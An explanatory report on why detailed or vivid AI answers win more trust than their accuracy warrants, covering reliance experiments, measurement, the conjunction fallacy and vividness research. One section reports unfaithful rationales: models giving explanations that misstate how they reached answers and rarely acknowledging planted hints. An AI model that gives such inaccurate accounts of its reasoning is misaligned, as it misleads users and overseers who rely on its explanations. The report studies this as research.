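# Detail, Vividness and Misplaced Trust in AI Answers

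## What does it mean to trust a detailed answer more than it deserves?

Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, usually give reasons for their answers, and these tend to include specifics such as names, dates, percentages and citations. Psychologists and computer scientists have studied whether this detail makes people accept answers more often than they should, given how accurate the answers are. Detail can be good evidence that an answer is right, since someone who knows the facts can usually supply it. But a language model can also supply detail for a wrong answer, and readers often have no quick way to check.

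Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 people trivia questions such as whether a cockroach or a moon jellyfish went to space first, and showed them answers from an invented AI system named Theta. The right answer is the jellyfish, which flew on the Space Shuttle Columbia in 1991. Some participants saw the wrong answer, either as a bare statement that a cockroach went first or followed by a paragraph in which the first cockroaches flew on "Sputnik 10 on March 29, 1961", as part of a wider programme of biological studies. Sputnik 10 was a real Soviet spacecraft, but it flew on 25 March, and the usual accounts of its cargo mention a dog, a mannequin, mice and frogs but no cockroach.

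Adding a paragraph of explanation doesn't make an answer true, but it did make participants in the experiment somewhat more likely to agree with it. Across the twelve questions, explanations raised agreement with wrong answers by about five percentage points, from 78.2% to 82.8%, and with right answers by eleven, from 67.2% to 78.2%. Without explanations, participants agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones, probably because Kim and colleagues had picked questions that most people in a pilot got wrong. Since explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers, it isn't obvious whether they helped overall.

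### Four things that tend to arrive together

Deleting the cockroach paragraph removed the date, roughly ninety words, and a closing claim that "the timeline confirms" the answer. Comparing the two versions therefore cannot show which of these changes mattered.

One possible meaning of "detail" is specificity, or how narrowly a statement pins down the facts. "A cockroach flew on 29 March 1961" is more specific than "a cockroach flew in the 1960s" because it rules out more possibilities. So it cannot be more probable, even if it makes the reader more confident.

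Vividness is how concrete, easy to picture and emotionally engaging a statement is, regardless of how many possibilities it rules out. A sentence about a cockroach scrabbling at the wall of its capsule while the rocket shook would be vivid, but it would give almost no information about which animal went first. Sputnik 10's international designation, 1961-009A, identifies exactly one spacecraft without being vivid.

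A writer can make an answer longer without adding particulars or imagery. Confident tone is also separate, since "I am sure" and "I am not sure" can introduce the same facts. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) varied tone and length independently by having models write explanations in nine styles, combining three levels of expressed confidence with three lengths. The shortest style gave only the answer and how sure the model was, in about nine words. The longest had a median of 115 words for one of the models. This design separates tone from length quite cleanly, but it does less to separate length from specificity, because a longer explanation normally contains more particulars.

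### What a rationale is, and what it need not be

A rationale is the supporting text a model gives with an answer. Many people read it as an account of how the model reached the answer, but it may not be one. Kim and colleagues note that such text describes why the answer is correct, not necessarily why the model gave it. Their own materials are an extreme case. The researchers chose the wrong answer themselves and then asked ChatGPT why it was correct, so the paragraph about Sputnik 10 could not have reported how the model reached that answer.

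A rationale is faithful to the degree that it reports what led the model to its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets out criteria for faithfulness in chain of thought, the step-by-step text that a model writes on the way to an answer. The conclusion must depend on the written steps, so that replacing one with its opposite would change the answer, and the steps must leave out no important cause. The steps should also follow sound standards of reasoning, though the paper applies this criterion less strictly because a model can faithfully report bad reasoning.

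Models often fall short of this even on easy problems. In one case that Barez and colleagues discuss, researchers looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, while it added 36 and 59. The model combined ordinary calculation with something like a lookup table for "a number near 36 plus a number near 60". When asked how it got the answer, it described the standard method of adding the digits and carrying the one. In another set of tests, researchers included a suggested answer in the question. Two reasoning models from early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, usually went along with the suggestion, but Claude acknowledged it only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

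*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) offers a reasonable objection to reading too much into those percentages. It argues that a rationale compresses the underlying process, so one that omits a hint may be incomplete without being false. That seems right about what the tests measure, but a rationale that omits what decided the answer still gives the reader no warning when that deciding factor was a mistake. *State over Tokens* (2025) distinguishes a faithful explanation from a merely plausible one, which lays out a valid path to the solution whether or not the model took it. Anthropic asks whether its own models are reporting their steps or sometimes "fabricating a plausible argument for a foregone conclusion".

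Readers do not seem to be good at telling whether an explanation shows how a model reached its answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed people a model's answers to hard exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Some participants also saw the model's reasoning trace, the text it had produced before its final answer. Others saw a justification written afterwards by a different model that knew only the problem and the answer. Participants said the justification helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer in 83.0% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the reasoning trace.

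Faithfulness is still separate from truth, because a model can report its process faithfully and be wrong, or reach a right answer and invent an account of how it did so. Someone who wants to know about cockroaches needs the date to be correct, and may not care how the model arrived at it.

Models probably supply rationales partly because of their training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's outputs, and developers train the model to produce the kind of output that people rate highly, usually using a second model, the reward model, in place of the raters. Kim and colleagues suggest that this training would shape the form of the answers, since people tend to favour longer and more detailed explanations.

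### How to measure misplaced trust

Trust in the ordinary sense is an attitude, and researchers can ask people to rate it on a seven-point scale, but the ratings are a poor guide to what people do. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) therefore separate trust from reliance, which means acting on or agreeing with an AI's answer. Overreliance is relying on a wrong answer, and underreliance is rejecting a right one. Raees and Papangelis also point out that someone who accepts everything from a very accurate system will score well without having judged any of its answers.

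The most direct measure of overreliance is the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that people judge to be right. In the cockroach experiment, it rose from 78.2% to 82.8%. This rate means little without the share of right answers people accept, because someone who rejects every answer has a false positive rate of zero.

Discrimination is how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, regardless of how readily they accept answers overall. When people give a confidence rating instead of a yes or no, researchers often measure discrimination with the AUC, short for "area under the curve". The AUC is the chance that a person gave higher confidence to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Steyvers and colleagues found that people who read a model's ordinary explanations scored only 0.59 to 0.60. The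 models' own confidence, taken from the probabilities they assigned to possible answers, scored 0.75 to 0.78. The models were from 2024 and earlier, so the exact numbers are dated. But the models had information about which answers were likely to be wrong, and their explanations did not convey much of it.

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the rate of being right. To measure it, researchers group judgements by confidence, find the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of answers that were right, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. If a system is right 70% of the time, a person who states 90% confidence in every answer is off by 20 points. Someone who states 70% every time is perfectly calibrated, even though they can't tell which answers are wrong.

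People can also become more confident without any change in how well they tell right answers from wrong ones. In the nine-style experiment, longer explanations made people more confident, but their average AUC was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the nine-word statements, a difference too small to treat as a real change. In the rest of this report, detail produces misplaced trust when it leads people to accept more wrong answers, or to feel surer of them, than they would have without it. The same detail may also help them accept right answers, so both effects need to be counted.

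### A worked example

Imagine that people judge 100 answers from an AI system, 70 of which are right. When they see only the answers, they accept 49 of the right ones and 15 of the wrong ones. When they also see rationales, they accept 63 right answers and 24 wrong ones. People judge correctly when they accept a right answer or reject a wrong one. In the lower half of the table, the acceptance rates are the same but only 30 of the 100 answers are right.

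| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 right, bare | 49 of 70 (70%) | 15 of 30 (50%) | 64 |
| 70 right, with rationales | 63 of 70 (90%) | 24 of 30 (80%) | 69 |
| 30 right, bare | 21 of 30 (70%) | 35 of 70 (50%) | 56 |
| 30 right, with rationales | 27 of 30 (90%) | 56 of 70 (80%) | 41 |

With the better system, rationales seem to help because correct judgements rise from 64 to 69, but people also accept nine more wrong answers. With the worse system, the same people respond to rationales in the same way, but their correct judgements fall from 56 to 41. At these rates, rationales raise overall accuracy if the system is right more than 60% of the time and lower it if the system is right less often.

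What the rationales have mostly done is shift people towards saying "correct". Signal detection theory, a framework from the study of perception, gives a way to separate such a shift from a change in discrimination. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to people taking advice from AI. Let *H* be the share of right answers accepted and *F* the false positive rate, and let *z* convert a rate into standard deviations above or below 50%. Then:

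- discrimination is *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), and higher is better;
- response bias is *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)], and a negative value means a tendency to accept.

In the invented example, adding rationales lowers *d′* from 0.52 to 0.44 and *c* from −0.26 to −1.06. People become much more willing to accept answers (*c*) and, if anything, slightly worse at telling correct ones from incorrect ones (*d′*).

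A person who accepted all 100 answers without reading them would make 70 correct judgements, one more than the 69. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) describes the general pattern: as people follow an AI more, their accuracy converges on the AI's own. Much of the apparent benefit in the top half of the table comes from people moving towards accepting every answer from a fairly good system.

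Whether rationales help also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In the top half of the table, rationales lead people to accept fourteen more right answers and nine more wrong ones. If accepting a wrong answer does twice as much damage as rejecting a right one, the rationales do more harm than good despite the higher score. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) accordingly defines over-reliance as a criterion "too lenient for the stakes", so whether someone is over-relying depends partly on the consequences of mistakes.

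Real results are messier than the invented ones. In the exam-problem study, where Palod and colleagues fixed the AI's accuracy at 50%, after-the-fact justifications raised acceptance of right answers from 60.4% to 74.0% and of wrong answers from 54.2% to 58.0%. Participants' overall accuracy rose from 53.8% to 58.3%. Palod and colleagues call these explanations persuasive but not informative. That seems too strong, because the gap between the two acceptance rates widened from about 6 points to 16, which would not normally happen if participants had simply become more willing to call any answer correct. The rise in acceptance of wrong answers was also small, about four judgements in a hundred, in a study with about 25 people per group and eight problems per person. Reasoning traces left acceptance of wrong answers almost unchanged at 54.0% and raised acceptance of right ones to 75.0%.

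People also don't always start out too trusting. Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 human judgements on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. The AI was right 77% of the time. When it contradicted a person's first judgement, people switched to its answer in only 34% of the cases where it was right, and kept their own answer in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. People in that position could do better by accepting the AI's answers more often, even if they got no better at spotting its mistakes.

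## Why can added detail make a claim seem more likely?

People sometimes judge a detailed claim to be more probable than a vaguer claim that it contains, which the laws of probability forbid. Take any two claims, A and B. A can be true along with B or without it, so

P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B).

The last term is a probability, so it can't be negative, and therefore P(A and B) ≤ P(A). This is the conjunction rule, and it is why adding an exact date to the cockroach's flight couldn't make the claim more probable. The rule holds whether or not A and B are related, and the difference between P(A) and P(A and B) is the probability that A is true without B.

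People commit the conjunction fallacy when they judge "A and B" more probable than A alone. This is the clearest case of detail raising belief when it logically can't raise probability, though it fits AI explanations less well than it first seems to.

### The Linda problem

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983) gave people a short sketch of an invented woman named Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, worried about discrimination and social justice as a student, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Participants then ranked eight statements about her from most to least probable. One was that Linda is a bank teller, and another was that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement.

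Of 88 undergraduates with no background in statistics, 89% ranked the feminist bank teller above the bank teller. Training made almost no difference in this version. Among 32 doctoral students in decision science at Stanford's business school, who had taken several advanced courses in probability and related subjects, 85% gave the same ranking.

Tversky and Kahneman expected people to notice that one statement contained the other. When people didn't, the psychologists tried what they called "increasingly desperate manipulations" to get them to follow the rule.

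| Task | Participants | Share who broke the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the more probable of the two statements | 142 undergraduates | 85% |
| Rate both statements on a nine-point scale | 119 undergraduates | 82% |
| Rate both, with "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" as the simpler one | 75 undergraduates | 57% |
| Choose one statement to bet on, for a hypothetical $10 | 60 undergraduates | 56% |
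| Rate both on the nine-point scale, after several statistics courses | 64 graduate students | 36% |

They also showed 58 undergraduates two written arguments. The first was that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so "bank teller" must be more likely. The second was that Linda resembles a feminist more than she resembles a bank teller, so "feminist bank teller" must be more likely. About 65% found the argument from resemblance more convincing. In interviews afterwards, most untrained participants didn't try to defend their answers, and one accepted the rule but said, "I thought you only asked for my opinion."

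The error depends on the sketch of Linda. When Tversky and Kahneman left it out and called her simply a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone ranked the statements correctly. So the longer statement attracts people because of how the added detail fits Linda, not because they assume more detail is better.

### Forecasts, causes and motives

Experts can make the same mistake on real questions that people make in the Linda problem, a puzzle about a fictional person. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman tested 115 people at an international congress on forecasting in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations that year. Poland was under martial law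 at the time, so an invasion was easy enough to imagine.

The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together, so the forecasters gave the more detailed event more than three times the probability. (These are geometric means, which stop a few large guesses from dominating when most estimates are tiny.) An experiment with 245 Canadian undergraduates found a similar pattern. The average estimate was 2.2% for a flood somewhere in North America that drowns over 1,000 people and 3.1% for such a flood caused by an earthquake in California.

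Each forecaster saw only one of the two statements. The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* notes that this rules out one innocent explanation, that people read the shorter statement as "a suspension but no invasion". But it also means that no individual forecaster contradicted themselves. Reading about Poland may have reminded some forecasters of a way relations could break down that people in the other group hadn't thought of. In that case, the error could be that the group given the shorter statement estimated too low, rather than that the other group estimated too high. The two averages are inconsistent either way, but the study doesn't show which group was closer to the truth.

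Doctors made the same mistake when they could compare the statements directly. Tversky and Kahneman asked 103 internists to rank symptoms by how likely a patient with a given condition was to have them. For a woman with a blood clot in the lung, the list included partial paralysis, a very unusual symptom, and partial paralysis together with shortness of breath, a typical one. Across five such problems, an average of 91% of answers ranked the combination as more likely than the unusual symptom alone.

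A detail can also make a claim more believable by supplying a cause. When 115 students were told only that a Mr F. had been picked at random for a health survey, 58% thought it more probable that he'd had a heart attack and was over 55 than that he'd had a heart attack. The share fell to 29% when the extra detail was that another man, Mr G., was over 55. Both versions add the same amount of information, but only the first helps to explain the heart attack.

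In the study most similar to an AI explaining its answer, students read about a secretive exporter under police investigation and ranked several possible findings by likelihood. Some saw "Mr. P. killed one of his employees", while others saw the same statement with the added motive of stopping the employee from talking to the police. Only 23% ranked the killing without a motive above the possibility that he was a drug addict, but 50% ranked the killing with a motive above it. The version with the motive is less probable, because he might have killed the employee for some other reason. Tversky and Kahneman found that adding a motive does most to make a claim seem likely when the motive is plausible but wouldn't have come to mind by itself. They warned that a lawyer who fills in unknown facts with guesses may strengthen a case even though "such additions can only lower probability".

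### Judging by fit

They explain the Linda result by proposing that people judge probability by representativeness, or how well something matches a mental model of the relevant type. Someone judging whether Linda is a bank teller compares her with their picture of one and finds a poor match. Adding feminism improves the match, just as adding eyebrows to a drawing of a face makes it look more like another face with eyebrows. The person then reports how good the match is as a probability.

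Judging likelihood by resemblance is reasonable most of the time, because traits that are representative of a group are usually common in it. But a representative trait can also be rare. About 65% of one group of students said that being divorced more than four times was more representative of a Hollywood actress than voting Democratic. In another group, 83% said that more Hollywood actresses vote Democratic than have been divorced more than four times. Both groups were probably right, because multiple divorces are part of the stereotype but rare.

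There is fairly direct evidence that something like this happens with Linda. When 88 students ranked the statements by how closely Linda resembled a typical member of each group, 85% put the feminist bank teller between the feminist and the bank teller. Average rankings by resemblance and by probability had a correlation of 0.98, where 1 would mean they lined up perfectly.

Representativeness is a less obvious explanation for the Poland and Mr F cases. For these, Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people find it easier to think about the chance of an effect *given* its cause than about the chance of both together. A break in relations is quite likely if Russia invades Poland. People's estimate of that chance then raises their estimate for the whole scenario, even though the invasion itself is improbable.

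### Listing the ways something could happen

Detail can also make a claim seem more likely without narrowing it. "Death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" describes the same event as "death from an accident", so the two are equally probable, but people tend to judge the longer description more probable. To explain this, Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in *Support Theory* (1994) that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves.

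On this account, each description has some amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001), in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, give the basic equation. If *s* is support, the judged probability of a hypothesis *H* as against an alternative *A* is

*s*(*H*) / [*s*(*H*) + *s*(*A*)].

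Splitting *H* into named cases, which psychologists call unpacking, can raise *s*(*H*) by reminding people of cases they had forgotten or by making them pay more attention to ones they knew about. Unpacking *A* has the opposite effect on *H*.

In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) tested this with 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. The doctors read about a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half of them gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half did the same for a longer list, which added three more diagnoses, including appendicitis. The researchers told everyone that the woman had only one condition and that the probabilities should add up to 100%.

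"None of the above" received an average of 50% with the short list. The same possibilities received 69% with the long list, which divided them into three new diagnoses and a narrower "none of the above". The estimate for gastroenteritis fell from 31% to 16%. In terms of the equation, with the short list, the unnamed diagnoses had as much support as the two named ones. If the support for those two stayed the same, naming three more diagnoses multiplied the support for the rest by about 2.2 (69 divided by 31, the percentage left for the original two).

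In another experiment, Redelmeier and colleagues asked 52 physicians in Tel Aviv about a 67-year-old man who'd had a heart attack. Each physician estimated the probability of one of four outcomes, which were that he would die in hospital, die within a year of leaving, live for between one and ten years, or live for more than ten years. Their average estimates were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, which add up to 164%. Each outcome seemed more likely to the physicians when it was described and the other three were not. Lawyers seem to do something similar. Fox and Birke (2002), in *Forecasting Trial Outcomes*, found that they gave higher probabilities to trial outcomes described in more detail.

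Unpacking differs from the conjunction fallacy because it joins possibilities with "or", while the Linda problem joins them with "and". With unpacking, it's also harder to tell which answer is wrong. A doctor who was reminded of appendicitis by the longer list might well give a better estimate than one who saw the short list and forgot about it. However, the four heart-attack estimates can't all be right, and every group's average was above the rate in the medical literature.

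Added detail doesn't always make a claim seem more likely, and an example that fits badly can make it seem less likely. Hadjichristidis and colleagues asked 162 students to judge how likely broad possibilities were, such as a cheerful eight-year-old hating some types of pets. The average estimate was 56.2% with no example and about the same, 57.3%, when the question named a typical example, such as tarantulas. When it named an untypical one, such as horses, the average fell to 44.6%, even though the question still covered every other type of pet.

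### Did people misunderstand the question?

The best-known criticism of the Linda problem is that participants are answering it sensibly. Gigerenzer (1991) argued that most of the supposed errors in this research do not violate probability theory, partly because some statisticians hold that probabilities apply only to repeated events. On that view, probability theory applies to the share of women like Linda who work in banks but not to whether one particular woman does, so participants have no rule to break. But most people who forecast elections or diagnose patients do want probabilities for single cases, and any consistent way of assigning them follows the rule that adding a detail to a claim cannot make it more probable.

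The more practical objection is that someone asked whether Linda is a bank teller or a feminist bank teller may take "bank teller" to mean "bank teller who isn't a feminist", because otherwise the question seems too silly to ask. Under that reading, choosing "feminist bank teller" is no mistake. Tversky and Kahneman tried the separate ratings and the "whether or not" wording to address this objection. They also asked 62 of the doctors what they had assumed about a symptom on the list, and 60 said they took it to be one of the patient's symptoms, not the only one.

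Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, note that dictionary meanings of "probable" include "plausible" and "credible", which need not obey the conjunction rule. They add that listeners expect a speaker to say only what is relevant. The sketch of Linda would be irrelevant to a question about mathematical probability, so people look for a meaning of "probable" that makes use of it.

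To check, Hertwig and Gigerenzer gave the problem to 18 students in Munich, 15 of whom broke the rule. The students then explained the German word for "probability" as if to someone who didn't know it. Only 7 of their 39 paraphrases were mathematical, and 12 of the 15 who broke the rule gave no mathematical paraphrase. This is good evidence that people understand the word in different ways. It is weaker evidence that those differences caused the students' answers, because the sample was small and the students explained the word only after ranking the statements. Someone who had just judged Linda by resemblance might explain the word in those terms, however they had first understood it.

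Tversky and Kahneman tested this with a bet, so the result doesn't depend on how people understand the word "probable". They described a die with four green faces and two red ones, and offered students $25 if the sequence they chose appeared somewhere in 20 rolls. One option was red-green-red-red-red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green at the front. The shorter sequence is the better bet because it appears whenever the longer one does, and sometimes without it. But the longer one has more green, so it looks more like what this die would produce. About half of the 260 students played for real money, and 65% of them chose the longer sequence, as did 62% of the others.

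Judging by the interviews, few of these students noticed that one sequence contained the other. Tversky and Kahneman gave a different group two arguments, a valid one that pointed this out and one based on resemblance, and 76% picked the valid one. A much smaller share had picked the valid argument about Linda. This suggests that many people can follow the rule once they see that it applies.

#### Counting people instead of judging one

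Gigerenzer also argued that errors shrink or vanish when people think in frequencies, and Tversky and Kahneman's own data partly support him. They asked students what percentage of the men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. About 65% gave a higher number for the second group than for the first. When the question was how many of 100 men fell into each group, only 25% did. That share fell to 11% when people also had to estimate the number of men over 55.

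Daniel Kahneman later found that the error came back when different people judged each group, because nobody could compare the two. Ralph Hertwig replied that the wording caused the error, because "bank tellers and active feminists" can mean everyone who is either one, just as "friends and colleagues" usually includes people who are only one or the other.

The two agreed on a joint test, with Barbara Mellers as referee. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) describes the test. Participants estimated how many of 100 people like Linda belonged to a group. Each person saw only one of the groups in the table, along with zero, one or five unrelated "filler" groups, such as high school teachers.

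| Average estimate out of 100 | One filler | No filler | Five fillers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Joined by "and" | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Joined by "and are" | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |
| Joined by "who are" | 34.6 | 23.1 | not tested |

Each side's predictions were only partly right. Both had predicted that "bank tellers who are feminists" would remove the error, but with one filler group the error remained. With no filler, the clearer wordings removed it, as Hertwig had expected. With five fillers and an instruction to rank the groups first, the error returned for the "and are" wording, as Kahneman had expected. He thought that comparing several groups encourages people to judge by overall impression. A parallel story about a man named James produced no error under any wording in the first experiment. Mellers and colleagues still disagreed about what the results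 meant when they published them.

I would not read much into any single column here, but the results for the clearer phrases are hard to explain as confusion about "and". Quite small changes to the task can also make the error appear or disappear.

#### Support instead of probability

Vincenzo Crupi, Branden Fitelson and Katya Tentori proposed another explanation in 2008. They suggest that people report how much the evidence supports a claim instead of how probable the claim is. Philosophers call this support confirmation. In its simplest form, it is how much the evidence changes the claim's probability, and it doesn't obey the conjunction rule.

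Suppose that 20 in every 1,000 women of Linda's age are bank tellers, and that 2 of those 20 are active feminists. Suppose also that 10 in every 1,000 women of her age who fit her description are bank tellers, and that 5 of those 10 are active feminists. The description then lowers the probability of "bank teller" from 2% to 1% and raises the probability of "feminist bank teller" from 0.2% to 0.5%. It is therefore evidence against "bank teller" and for "feminist bank teller", even though "feminist bank teller" is still only half as likely.

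Tversky and Kahneman had considered a related idea, that people judge how likely the description would be if the statement were true. They rejected it because of a question about the tennis champion Björn Borg. Asked to suppose that Borg would reach the 1981 Wimbledon final, 72% of 93 people thought he was more likely to lose the first set but win the match than to lose the first set. They argued that it makes no sense to judge the chance of reaching a final from its result. But this argument works less well against confirmation, because Borg's five straight titles are evidence that he would recover from losing a set.

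I find the confirmation account the most persuasive of these because it explains why the answers feel so reasonable. But the answers can still be harmful. When people were asked to bet on a statement about Linda, 56% chose the feminist bank teller, even though a bet pays out only if the statement is true, no matter how well the evidence supports it.

Clearer wording, bets, framing the problem in frequencies, and training all reduce the error, sometimes by a lot, and in some versions it disappears. But misunderstood words can't explain the error in the die problem, where the statements contained neither "and" nor "probable". *Quantum-like models cannot account for the conjunction fallacy* (2016) also concludes that the fallacy persists in careful tests of what people take these words to mean. Payment may not help much by itself. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018) cites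 research in which payment and feedback reduced the error only when the problem was also made simpler.

### From Linda to an AI's reasons

When a language model adds a rationale to its answer, each added claim is another chance to be wrong. If a rationale makes ten independent statements, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95^10, or about 60%. The rationale would therefore contain at least one error about 40% of the time.

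The statements in a real rationale are rarely independent, so 60% is an illustration. The chance that the whole paragraph is right would be 95% if the statements were all true or all false together, and 50% if no two were ever false at the same time. Except at the very top of this range, the chance is lower than most readers would probably guess from looking at one sentence at a time.

However, this is the probability that the entire rationale is true, and the answer can be right even when part of the rationale is false. In the trivia question from Kim and colleagues' experiment, the jellyfish flew on the shuttle Columbia. If a model's rationale had named Discovery instead, its answer would still have been right.

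How much an error matters depends on the kind of question. Suppose the ten statements would guarantee the answer if they were all true, and let *q* be the chance that the answer is right even if at least one is false. Then the probability that the answer is right is about 0.6 + 0.4*q*. For a question with two possible answers, *q* might be around one half, which gives 80%. For a long calculation that could end in almost any number, *q* might be close to zero, because one wrong step would usually make the result wrong.

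A rationale can also be evidence. Before reading it, someone judges how probable the answer is, and afterwards they judge how probable it is *given that the model wrote this rationale*. The conjunction rule doesn't determine which probability should be higher. If models tend to write convincing, specific reasons more often for right answers than for wrong ones, the reasons should make a reader more confident, by an amount that depends on the size of that difference. A person who goes from 60% to 75% after reading the reasons may have misjudged the evidence, but they haven't committed a conjunction fallacy.

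Readers would commit the conjunction fallacy if they thought that an answer and all of its supporting details were more likely to be true than the answer alone. Someone who gives the jellyfish answer a 75% chance of being true can coherently give the whole paragraph about the jellyfish a 50% chance, but not 85%.

This means the rise in agreement with wrong answers that Kim and colleagues found isn't an example of the fallacy, because it concerned agreement with the answer, not with every claim in the explanation. To test for the fallacy, researchers would also have to ask about the whole explanation, just as Tversky and Kahneman asked forecasters about the invasion and the suspension together.

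The psychology behind the fallacy could still affect how people judge the answer. The Sputnik 10 paragraph fits what many people know about the early space race, when the Soviet Union was sending animals into orbit. A reader may sense that fit without knowing whether a cockroach was on board. The exporter's motive similarly made a killing easier to believe, without any evidence that it was the actual motive. These experiments didn't test AI explanations, so this account of why explanations persuade is a guess.

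A rationale usually spells out one answer and leaves the alternatives as "something else". Support theory suggests that this could also make the answer seem more likely, although the theory is about listing the cases of an event, which isn't quite the same as giving reasons for an answer. If two answers start with equal support and the rationale doubles the support for one, its judged probability rises from 50% to 67%, even if an equally good paragraph for the other answer would bring it back to 50%. Redelmeier and colleagues recommend that doctors spell out the alternatives to a diagnosis for much the same reason.

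Whether a reader needs only the answer to be right, or the whole account, also depends on how they plan to use the text. Someone who only wants to settle the trivia question can ignore a wrong date, but someone who copies the paragraph into a school report is relying on all ten statements, so the 60% figure is the relevant one for them.

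## Do vivid details persuade people?

Linda's feminism made a claim fit a stereotype, and the exporter's motive gave a killing a cause. A more popular idea is that details persuade people simply by being vivid. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross made the best-known case for it in their 1980 book *Human Inference*, arguing that people are "more influenced by vivid, concrete information than by pallid and abstract propositions", even when the vivid information is weaker evidence.

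Nisbett's favourite example was someone choosing a car. A survey of several hundred owners shows that Volvos rarely break down. Then a guest at a party says his brother-in-law's Volvo needed one expensive repair after another until he sold it for scrap. The story adds only one car to a sample of hundreds, so it should barely affect the buyer's decision, but many buyers would probably decide against the Volvo.

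Nisbett and Ross's definition of vividness includes concreteness, emotional interest, and closeness in time or place (Blondé and Girandola, 2016, *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness*). They expected vivid information to persuade because people may pay more attention to it, think it over more, and remember it more easily when making a judgement (Smith and Shaffer, 2000, *Vividness Can Undermine or Enhance Message Processing*).

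### Early experiments found little

Two years after the book came out, Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the experiments and concluded that the vividness effect was "weak if existent at all". They partly blamed the experiments, because researchers had made messages vivid in many loosely defined ways, such as playing a recording instead of handing out a printed text. An experiment might therefore have found no effect only because its vivid version wasn't very vivid.

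Their other explanation was that vividness may work mainly by attracting attention. Outside the laboratory, a vivid message may draw people's attention away from other things they could look at. But participants in an experiment usually get one message and know they're supposed to attend to it, so vividness would have little effect there.

Two experiments that Taylor and Thompson published with Rebecca Collins and Joanne Wood in 1988 suggest why the idea is so popular. Participants rated vivid messages as more persuasive, but those messages didn't change their own attitudes any more than plain ones did. People may assume that an interesting message must be convincing.

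### When vividness helps and when it backfires

If the attention explanation is right, vividness should help most when people are free to ignore the message. *Vividness can undermine the persuasiveness of messages* (Frey and Eagly, 1993) tested this with recorded messages on two social issues. Some participants knew they should listen carefully, and others heard the message as if by accident.

Among people who heard the messages incidentally, the vivid versions were less memorable and less persuasive than the plain ones, the opposite of what Frey and Eagly had expected. They concluded that the colourful language and metaphors interfered with the argument.

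Smith and Shaffer thought the particular images might explain this. One message argued that airlines shouldn't publicise terrorist threats, because publicity gives terrorists what they want. The vivid version called the terrorists "foaming martyrs". Someone who pictures a foaming martyr on their flight would probably want to hear about the threat, so the image works against the argument.

To test this, they gave 288 students a message on the same topic in a plain version or one of two vivid versions. One vivid version was close to Frey and Eagly's. The other used images that supported the argument, such as a spotty prankster phoning in fake threats. Each version contained either strong arguments or weak ones, such as that panicking passengers might be sick on the airport carpet. Participants then rated their attitude from 1 to 9, with higher numbers meaning more agreement with the message.

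| Average attitude | Plain | Vivid, images off the point | Vivid, images that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak arguments | 3.67 | 4.08 | 3.90 |
| Strong arguments | 5.75 | 5.27 | 6.49 |
| Difference | 2.08 | 1.19 | 2.59 |

The bottom row roughly measures how well people told strong arguments from weak ones, by showing how much more favorably they judged the strong ones. Images that fitted the message helped strong arguments more than weak ones, while irrelevant images made the difference in judgments smaller. Across all participants, only the contrast between the two vivid versions was statistically clear, and it came from people who said they didn't much enjoy effortful thinking. The others told strong arguments from weak ones about equally well in every version.

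Kisielius and Sternthal (1984) suggest in *Detecting and explaining vividness effects in attitudinal judgments* that the effect of vividness depends on how favourable the available information is. A vivid description of a product might therefore remind people of reasons to dislike it. In *Examining the Vividness Controversy* (1986), they use the same idea to explain why vividness so often has no effect.

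#### What the experiments add up to

Blondé and Girandola combined the results of 43 experiments, which had 7,575 participants in total. On average, vivid messages shifted attitudes by 0.31 standard deviations more than plain ones did (*d* = 0.31), and stated intentions by 0.39. With an effect of 0.31, a randomly chosen person who saw the vivid message would have a more favourable attitude than a randomly chosen person who saw the plain one about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if vividness had no effect.

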